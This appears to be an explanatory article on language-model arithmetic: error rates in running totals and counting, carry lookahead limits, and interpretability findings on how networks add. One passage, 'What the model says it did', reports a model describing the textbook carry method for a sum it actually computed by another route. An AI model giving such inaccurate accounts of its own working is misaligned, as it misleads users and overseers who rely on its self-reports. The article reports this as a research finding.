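The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. Copying the code and adding the numbers went wrong in about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps, with no clear rise over the run. The error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. In some of these errors, the model missed a repeat after a gap of 150 or 300 records, but in many it mistook a new code for a repeat. The equivalent for an order would be deciding whether a "large coke" that comes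 late in the order is already on the list.

Serval's count stayed correct much longer than the running totals in the dictionary task, but adding 1 to the previous number is far easier than looking up a value and adding it. The count still went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. On one machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had the wrong count. The same text had no measurable effect on the sums.

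Useful text also caused errors. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model spot repeats somewhat better, but it made the count wrong in all 20 runs.

At around step 100, Serval also raised the count by 10 in the model's own line in the history, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in every run. Reminders also helped when the irrelevant text was present, where none of 20 runs had a counting error, compared with 15 of 20 without reminders.

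These results come from one small model that couldn't write out its reasoning, so the rates won't carry over to a large reasoning model. The pattern is still relevant to ordering, because customers ask about allergens and opening hours between items. A model may be more likely to lose a running total that appears only in its last reply than to get the current line's arithmetic wrong.

### What written steps change

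Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and asked for a single total. They searched for the largest number of words a model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, and none of the large models tested this way got past six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models struggle to add several numbers in one go because they predict carries by looking only one digit ahead. This works fairly well for two numbers but breaks down with more, because the carries become more complicated. Sinha and colleagues note that a network could in theory add a whole list in parallel, without written steps, so this limit may change with training.

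The best reasoning models of 2025 got much further. The values in the last two columns of this table come from the horizon formula with s = 0.8, assuming a constant error rate.

| Model, with reasoning | Words at 80% accuracy | Errors per 10,000 steps | Chance that a 20-word total is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1.0 | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 5.2 | 99.0% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 5.8 | 98.8% |
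| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 18.6 | 96.3% |

These figures are rough because Sinha and colleagues could afford only 20 to 50 runs per frontier model. With 20 runs, an observed accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Sampling noise could explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, but the gap between GPT-5 and the others is too large for that.

Results are mixed on whether customers should give their order one item at a time or all at once. With the total number of steps held fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse when the steps were split into many small turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with either the fewest or the most turns, and badly in between.

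No one seems to have published results for the same test on the frontier models of late 2026. They would probably score higher, given how much long addition has improved since 2025. But they still make small mistakes that add up. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested models on a guessing game in which one wrong answer ruins everything after it. Five leading models gave no wrong answers in 40 games with 16 articles, but Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in five of its eight games.

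### Carrying exact values through 196 steps

A test from September 2026 seems at first to refute the horizon formula. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns any message into a 128-bit fingerprint. MD5 has 64 rounds, and the model had to carry four numbers of up to ten digits from each round to the next. It did the computation in 196 calls to simple tools. A single wrong digit anywhere produces a very different fingerprint, and they avoided well-known inputs whose fingerprints the model might have memorised.

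The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass the right numbers to the right tool in the right order. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a result were exactly right. Pai and Xian contrast this with the usual pessimism about compounding errors, under which a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 196 steps without a mistake only 14% of the time.

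But the formula predicts 21 out of 34 if step accuracy is about 99.75%. The result is therefore consistent with the formula, and is evidence against the assumption that step accuracy must be much lower, even for a model that uses only about 5.5 billion of its parameters at a time.

The success rate is also on the high side because it excludes another 71 runs on the same servers that never produced a result. In those runs, the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 20%. On a second provider's servers, the same model finished only two runs and got both wrong.

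Whether the model could see its earlier reasoning made the biggest difference. When the software fed that reasoning back at each turn, the model could get through all 196 steps. When the software removed it, the success rate fell sharply. Putting exactly the same text into the model's visible replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 result, where deleting old reasoning may have protected the models from their own mistakes. But the tasks differ, because the last reply in the dictionary task contains everything the model needs, while in MD5 the model has to keep track of four numbers and its place in a long procedure.

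Seven of the longer runs failed by jumping from round 39 to round 48. None of the successful runs did this. For an order, that would be like leaving out eight consecutive lines and adding up the rest correctly.

Pai and Xian also tried replacing the tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and returned the most common answer. Most failures still came from the first copy passing on a wrong number. Correcting all of the second copy's arithmetic didn't fix those runs.

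### A curve with a plateau

Under the horizon formula, accuracy falls from the first step. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) instead propose a curve in which accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then drops as tasks get longer.

They reason that at each step of a repetitive task, the model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest, but in practice it gives the others a little weight. These small errors accumulate as the task gets longer, and they cause a mistake once their sum is large enough to make a wrong token score higher than the right one. On this account, a model makes almost no mistakes on short tasks because choosing a definite token at each step removes the small errors.

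For a task of length c, the predicted accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. The number r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of different ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Both depend on the model and the prompt. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The difference from a constant error rate is easiest to see if both curves pass through 50% at 100 steps.

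| Steps | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

If a shop knows only that a model fails on half of 100-item orders, the first curve predicts that the model will get one 20-item order in eight wrong, and the second predicts that it will almost never get one wrong. The 20-word estimates in the earlier table assume a constant error rate, so they would be too pessimistic if the second curve is right.

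Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on. The eight tasks included reversing a list, multiplying, moving the disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and several kinds of addition. In the task most like a running total, the model repeatedly multiplied a number by one value and added another, with every value between −9 and 9. The formula fitted most of the results well, and they report that one that assumed a constant, independent error rate did not.

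The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, since that accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt specified a method for adding digit by digit, the model's accuracy did fit the formula. Raju and Netrapalli infer that the model had been switching between methods depending on the length of the numbers. That would be consistent with the uneven accuracy that Bie and colleagues saw in long sums.

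The plateau may not be a reliable guide to pricing an order, because none of the eight tasks involves looking up values in a table. The formula also overestimated how well Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed short lists, the relevant lengths here. A version of the formula in which the noise grows more slowly with length fitted about as well, so the good fit doesn't confirm the explanation.

The results also add evidence that a model can fail on long inputs even when it has a procedure. For the Tower of Hanoi and one other task, the prompt gave the full method, and accuracy still fell with length along the same kind of curve.

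### Counting identical items

An order for a large party might list "coke" once per guest instead of giving a quantity, so the model has to count the repeats. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models can count a string of identical items. They define a model's limit as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. The median limit was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

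Accuracy fell suddenly as the strings got longer, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a tenth of the model's limit, which is about five items for a model with a limit of 50. Neither a constant error rate nor Raju and Netrapalli's curve with q = 2 describes a fall this sudden. With the same 50% point, the first would spread it from about 16 items to 116, and the second from 33 to 88.

Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, and others were off by exactly a round amount. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. This error persisted when the model was asked for the number in words or as separate digits, so it probably arises before the model writes out the final answer.

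Changing the symbol or the punctuation can also shift the limit severalfold. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 with commas in between, but only up to 19 with section signs. A counting procedure that worked on any item wouldn't depend on the punctuation, so this is some evidence that models use something more tied to particular inputs, at least for this task.

Reasoning helped a lot with the dictionary task but made no difference to the typical counting limit. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change was zero, even though reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Their explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can find the matching place in the input again. After writing "30 so far", the model can't identify which of the identical items was the thirtieth. Three of the models handled lengths up to several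 times their counting limits on tasks with a running value that they could write down and match to a place in the text.

An itemised order is usually easier because its lines differ, as "4 notebooks" and "12 pens" do, so a note beside each line stays attached to it. But different items don't guarantee a correct count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-32B, a 2024 model, on lists of ordinary words such as "beach", "door" and "window". On lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, the model counted correctly only 5%, 25% and 0% of the time. Yet a simple statistical readout of its internal state recovered the right number at least 75% of the time at every length, so the model often had the correct count internally but didn't give it as the answer.

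### Totals from real documents

Most price lists are much messier than a dictionary of 100 words. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) tested models on financial spreadsheets. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the last two with reasoning) correctly answered 93.6% of simple lookup questions, 76.2% of questions that required combining several values, 66.7% of counting questions and 33.3% of the most complex aggregations. So lookup, which was almost perfect in the dictionary task, becomes a real source of error in messier tables. These models are several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

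Accuracy also drops when an answer depends on many entries. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) asked questions about long logs of an AI agent's actions. When the model combined the entries itself, it correctly answered 89% of questions involving one to five steps of the log, 81% of those involving six to 15, and 3% of those involving more than 100. When a program combined the entries, accuracy on that last group was 50%. Even with reasoning, gpt-oss-120b did much worse without the program, correctly answering 10.8% of 37 questions involving more than 100 steps, compared with 62.2% with it.

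In accounting, models can find the right amounts and still report the wrong total. *FinBalance* (2026) gave six models sets of business documents and asked for the bookkeeping entries and the final balance sheet. Adding up DeepSeek Chat's entries gave the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the balance sheet the model reported was correct in only 6.7%. Four of the six models had a large gap of this kind.

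## How does a model compute a sum when it answers at once?

A model that answers at once makes a single pass through its network for each token of the total. The network keeps a long list of numbers for every token of the prompt, and a few dozen layers update these lists one after another. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and then neurons change each token's list separately. For "36 + 59 =", attention has to bring both numbers to the equals sign, and the neurons there have to turn them into 95.

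The model acquired these steps in training, which adjusted billions of weights to improve its predictions. Because nobody programmed the steps, researchers have to work out by experiment what the trained model does.

### Testing a claim about the inside of a network

Researchers usually begin by recording the network's activity on many sums and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a quantity from it, such as the answer or a carry. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama-3-8B in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Their probes recovered the answer reliably only at the last token of the prompt, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

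A probe shows that the information is there, but the model might not be using it. To test this, researchers change the activity and see whether the answer changes as predicted. In activation patching, they store one component's activity during one sum and insert it during another. Nikankin and colleagues ran "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity from an unrelated sum such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. Researchers can also switch a component off, or push the activity in a chosen direction and check which answers change.

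The patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this pathway with its average, the score of the correct answer stayed at 96% of its normal level. They used only problems the model had solved, so the result describes how it gets sums right.

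### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the arithmetic working, and many of them responded to patterns a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, or when one of the two inputs is within a certain range.

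Several rules of this kind can together give the answer, though no single one does. In this illustration for 226 − 68, the first rule comes from the real neuron and the other three are invented examples of the same kind.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | | yes | 3 |
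| 157 | yes | | | yes | 2 |
| **158** | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | | 3 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules. Each neuron in the network adds a small amount to the scores of certain numbers, and the network outputs the number with the highest total score.

To test this account, the researchers tried to sort the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by type of rule, and could classify 91% of them. They then switched off one type at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero because other rules still contributed to the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

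Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons but slightly less total support for the correct number, so this kind of error can't be traced to a faulty step.

The researchers also checked whether such rules had replaced an earlier method during training. They found no sign of a competing mechanism in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training snapshots. The earliest snapshot that did arithmetic well already relied on the rules, and the model built up its final set gradually.

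### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama-3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number *a* partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on circles. The circles have periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which means that the position repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Each circle contributes two coordinates,

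cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T),

so the line and four circles make nine coordinates in all. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, like a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for the version with four circles.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, as when a clock hand moves on by some hours. (Earlier researchers had found this "Clock" method in small networks trained only on arithmetic.) For 36 + 59, the angles work out like this:

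| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles, less full turns | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 and so on |

The line distinguishes an answer of 95 from one of 195. The smaller circles would correct small errors on the largest circle. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a small error there could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but they are 36° apart on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for this reason, and their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added using only the line.

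To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers removed the activity for one of the numbers and put back only the helix's nine coordinates. This raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for putting back all the original activity and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with nine components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

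Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages of the computation. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The evidence is weakest for the middle stage. They suggest that the network uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles, but they could not isolate that computation.

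The helix also explained less when the task was multiplying a number by 1.5, and it did worse there than the statistical summary. The evidence for the helix account is therefore stronger for adding the lines of an order than for multiplying a price by a quantity.

The partial rules and the helix mostly seem to describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron whose activity repeats every ten numbers implements an "ends in 8" rule in one account and reads the circle with period 10 in the other. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several. They disagree about whether the whole mechanism counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models learned a complex one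 from ordinary text. Isolating the rotation would help to settle this, because a single operation that works for every pair of numbers is much closer to a procedure than a large collection of overlapping rules.

### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They first built a substitute for the model's neurons out of 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to something a person can name. They then traced which features led to an answer and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

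"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other computes the last digit exactly, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that leads to "ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

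This method has no separate step for carrying. The rough estimate determines the tens digit and only has to be accurate to within 5. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and that wrong answer would look exactly like a forgotten carry. The pizza chatbot's total that was a dollar short could have arisen in a similar way, so an error the size of one carry is weaker evidence of a column-by-column procedure than it seems.

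The model evidently uses the feature for 6 + 9 in many kinds of text, not just in questions about sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, in a column of costs and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

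The model can also use an intermediate result without writing it down. When it completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 pushed towards the answer 9, but they also passed the 9 on to the multiplication. The model needs to chain steps in this way to give only the total for a line such as "two pizzas plus a coke".

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does.

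### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied with the school method, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the 95 in the same conversation, they again found the features for rough size and last digit.

Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever computation produced them. Nothing in this process makes the description match the computation. When presenting the research, Anthropic similarly said that talking with a model reveals only a limited amount about how it works.

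If a customer asks a chatbot how it reached a total that it gave at once, a description of the textbook method is no evidence that the chatbot used that method. When a model writes the steps before the total, though, those steps can affect the total.

### A carry from two columns away

Because a model writes the first digit before the others, it has to anticipate any carry from the columns to the right. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that models check only the next column.

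In 147 + 293 = 440, the tens digits add up to 4 + 9 = 13, which guarantees a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are, so the first digit must be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 4 + 5 = 9, which gives a carry only if the units carry too. They do, since 7 + 5 = 12, but a model that uses only the tens digits to predict the carry can't determine whether the first digit should be 3 or 4.

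The probe results fit this idea. While Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma models were writing the hundreds digit, probes could recover the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The tens digit was easier to recover.

Baeumel and colleagues also patched the neurons for the tens digit in Gemma-2-9B. While the model was adding 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced these neurons' activity with activity from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8 points. These neurons therefore pass on information about the carry, but an effect of this size doesn't rule out other influences.

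The models made errors mostly where the account predicts them. When the tens didn't add up to 9, they almost always got the first digit right. When the tens did add up to 9, Baeumel and colleagues found that Mistral-7B got the first digit right in 77% of sums with a carry from the units and 71% of sums without one. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 81% and 86%.

But these figures are too high for a strict one-digit lookahead. A model with no information about the units can't distinguish the two cases, so it should average 50% across them, however often it carries. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma 83.5%, so both must have had some information about the units, but not enough to be reliable.

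A wrong first digit can also affect the digits after it. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that starts with 3 tends to write 391 rather than 301, which keeps the answer close to the true sum. In prices, that would be $3.91 instead of $4.01, an error that is easy to miss.

Using longer tokens moves the errors to the boundaries between tokens. Llama-3-8B writes 402 as a single token and had no trouble with the three-digit cases. With six-digit numbers, it has to write the first three digits before the last three, and it made the same kind of error at the boundary. For example, in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the carry into the thousands starts in the tens, two columns away. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 behaved the same way.

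### Why three numbers are harder than two

With two numbers, the largest possible carry is 1, so only a column that adds up to 9 leaves the next carry uncertain. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, so column sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19 all leave the next carry uncertain. With four numbers, nine column sums do. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the ones.

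If the digits are random, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. For *k* numbers (up to ten), the next column alone therefore leaves the carry open in

(k − 1)/10

of cases. A model that guesses in those cases gets the first digit wrong half the time, which gives the predictions in the second column below. (The paper's own predictions are two to three points higher, because they treat every possible column sum as equally likely, although 9 is the most common sum of two digits.) The other columns show what happened when the models had to add three-digit numbers without a worked example.

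| Numbers added | First digit, predicted | First digit, Gemma-7B | Units digit, Gemma-7B | Whole answer, Gemma-7B | Whole answer, Mistral-7B | Whole answer, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 85.1% | 75.3% | 66.4% | 64.9% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 85% | 83.4% | 58.3% | 37.6% | 41.7% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 80.4% | 39.9% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 25.9% |

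The predictions for the first digit are fairly good, but they don't explain most of the collapse in accuracy. The units digit needs no carry, yet Gemma-7B got it wrong in over 40% of sums with four numbers, far more often than the first digit. Uncertain carries partly explain why long sums are hard, but these models also had trouble adding the last digits of four or five numbers. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that a lack of training examples contributes to the errors on the longest sums, but they didn't test this.

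A model that writes only the total of a four-line order has to do this kind of sum. If it instead writes a running total as it adds each line, each step is a two-number sum, which all three models handled much better.

### The carry as a noisy estimate

If models have some information about distant columns, a better description might be that they estimate the carry. Wen and colleagues developed this idea with Qwen3-4B, the small model whose off-by-one errors clustered near the borders between carries. They define a carry potential Φ, which adds up the columns to the right, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before:

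Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.40, so the carry is also 1, but Φ is much further from 1, where the carry changes from 0 to 1.

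Wen and colleagues suppose that the network works with Φ plus random noise and then rounds down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ the size of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The best fit to Qwen3-4B's errors was a σ of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would get the carry wrong about 34% of the time at Φ = 1.02 and almost never at 1.40.

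This would also explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than a strict one-digit lookahead allows. The units digits do affect the answer, but so weakly that noise often hides their effect. With Qwen's noise level, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 72% when two tens digits add up to 9, close to Mistral's average of 74%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the models differ and the fit came from sums of three ten-digit numbers.

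Wen and colleagues tested the idea by pushing the network's activity in the direction that separates carries of 1 from carries of 2. In the example they report, answers near a border flipped after a push of 0.1 to 0.3, while answers far from one needed about 0.5. They also used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the activity, and computed the digit from those. Replacing the probe's carry with the true carry raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while replacing the column sum instead raised it only to 90.5%, so most of the errors came from the carry. The evidence comes from one small model that writes single digits, and the study did not locate the parts of the network that compute the estimate.

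### Neither stored answers nor the school method

These mechanisms calculate totals rather than look them up in a memorised table. About half a million additions of whole numbers have a result of up to 1,000, and Llama-3-8B handles them largely with 3,200 neurons, most of which respond to broad classes of numbers. The same feature for 6 + 9 works in a sum, a citation and a table. A model of this kind can add a shop's new price even if that price has not appeared in any earlier order.

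The models studied here work out the last digit and the approximate size of a sum separately, and they become unreliable when a carry depends on distant columns. The school procedure, by contrast, works from right to left and passes on an exact carry, so it is as reliable for the tenth column as for the second. GPT-J even seems to represent numbers differently from 100 onwards, which is odd for a rule meant to apply to all numbers.

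The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits Hu and colleagues' definition of rule-based reasoning well, since it needs only the 100 sums of two single digits. The model's estimate of the sum's size doesn't fit the definition, because it is accurate only to within a margin and fails in predictable places. On balance, the evidence suggests that the model uses a partial procedure, which combines a sound rule for the last digit with an approximation for the rest.

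If an error in a total comes from the digits themselves, repeating the question in the same words is likely to reproduce it. Changing the order of the items or adding them in smaller groups would be a better test.

### How far this applies to newer models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model by 2024 standards. Some research from 2026 uses the same model families. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes digit representations with a rotational structure, which fits the helix account, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of how models do arithmetic an open problem.

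Measurements of what the largest models can do without written steps are also scarce. The 2026 tests of immediate multiplication described earlier used small open models. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers frontier models, but it mixes reasoning and factual questions and measures difficulty by how long a person would need. By that measure, the length of tasks that models can do without a chain of thought has doubled about once a year. An earlier study found that the length doubled every 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning, not to more reasoning within a single pass.

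Immediate answers are therefore improving too, but the study doesn't report accuracy on plain sums. It also can't show whether a frontier model of late 2026 still estimates its carries or has learned to compute them exactly. The only size comparison here, between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3, found the same lookahead limit in both.

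## What does training on questions and answers alone teach?

Large models learn arithmetic from so much varied text that nobody can trace their partial rules to one kind of training. Answer-only training is easier to study because researchers can choose exactly which questions to leave out when they train a network, and then test it on those.

Training on questions and answers alone adjusts the network until its answers match the given ones. An association that works on the training questions matches them as well as the general rule does, which supports the common claim that such training produces only answer patterns. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 provide strong evidence for this claim, but experiments with small networks contradict at least its strong form.

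### Products inside and outside the training range

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication. They listed every problem up to three digits by three digits or four digits by two, about 1.8 million, and kept back a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing. The training examples gave the question and the answer, with no working.

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on multiplication problems held out of its training, but its accuracy fell sharply on problems with larger numbers. Without such training, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time in early 2023.

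Dziri and colleagues continued training for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement outside the training range. Tokenization wasn't the whole problem, because when they trained GPT2-XL from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits, it still failed on products of two three-digit numbers. Training on every product soon becomes impractical as the numbers get larger. They estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 on every product up to five digits by five would have taken 9.1 billion examples and cost about $12 million.

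They also worked out which shortcuts the data offer. For an output digit Y and some of the input digits X, they computed

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The result is 1 if X settles Y completely and 0 if X gives no information about it. For products of two four-digit numbers, the values are:

| Digit of the product | Input digits | Share of uncertainty removed |
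|---|---|---|
| First | First digit of each number | 79% |
| Second | First digit of each number | 9% |
| Second to last | Last digit of each number | 10% |
| Last | Last digit of each number | 100% |

So a network can learn each outer digit from two input digits, but it can't learn the inner digits that way. The models Dziri and colleagues tested often got the outer digits right even when the answer as a whole was wrong. This resembles the separate paths for rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

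The GPT-3 result leaves open whether the model had learned a rule. Failure on larger numbers shows a lack of length generalisation, but a model could have a sound method for three-digit numbers and not know how to extend it. Success inside the range doesn't establish a rule either, because the training data contained most of the neighbours of every test question. A model could have answered 412 × 367 by adjusting what it had learned from 412 × 366 and 413 × 367.

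### A gap in the addition table

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to add numbers up to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. When they left out only a block of sums around 50 + 50, it had more than 95% of the sums to learn from, but it failed in the middle of the block, where the neighbouring sums were also missing. It did well near the edges, where similar sums remained in the training data.

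The hole appeared wherever they put the block. It also appeared when they extended the numbers to 500 and enlarged the block to match, and when they repeated some examples to make every number equally common. It disappeared when they shrank the block to the sums of numbers from 45 to 55.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on nearby cases, but the design allows another explanation for part of the result. The large block covers 40 to 60 in both numbers, so it contains every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5 (400 of its 441 sums). A network that had learned column addition, with a separate table of digit sums for each column, would never have seen 4 + 4 in the tens column and could fail for that reason alone. The small block leaves such sums, like 41 + 43, in the training data, and GPT-2 made no mistakes on that block. But GPT-2 also did well near the edges of the large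 block, where those digit pairs were missing too. Missing pairs can't explain that success, so that part of the result does point to nearby cases.

The effect was weaker in a stronger model. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, because such sums are less likely to be in the pretraining data.

| Model | Accuracy inside the removed block | Accuracy with a random split |
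|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch | 30.2% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 97.5% | 99.98% |

GPT-3.5's error rate was over a hundred times higher inside the block, so the missing examples mattered. Still, it got 97.5% of these sums right, even though a sum in the middle of the block was about 150 away from the nearest training example. Hu and colleagues suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant cases. That may be true, but if a case 150 away counts as similar, it is hard to say what result would show that a model follows a rule.

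Pretraining seems to make much of the difference. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B showed no clear hole after fine-tuning on base-9 addition, but the hole came back when the letters A to I replaced the digits 0 to 8. The sums were the same, so the model had apparently been using knowledge of digits from pretraining and could not learn an equivalent for letters from the answers alone. Even with ordinary digits, it did not learn a rule that worked for numbers of every length. Its accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit numbers to 74% on five-digit numbers and 51% on six-digit numbers.

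### An exact rule learned from answers

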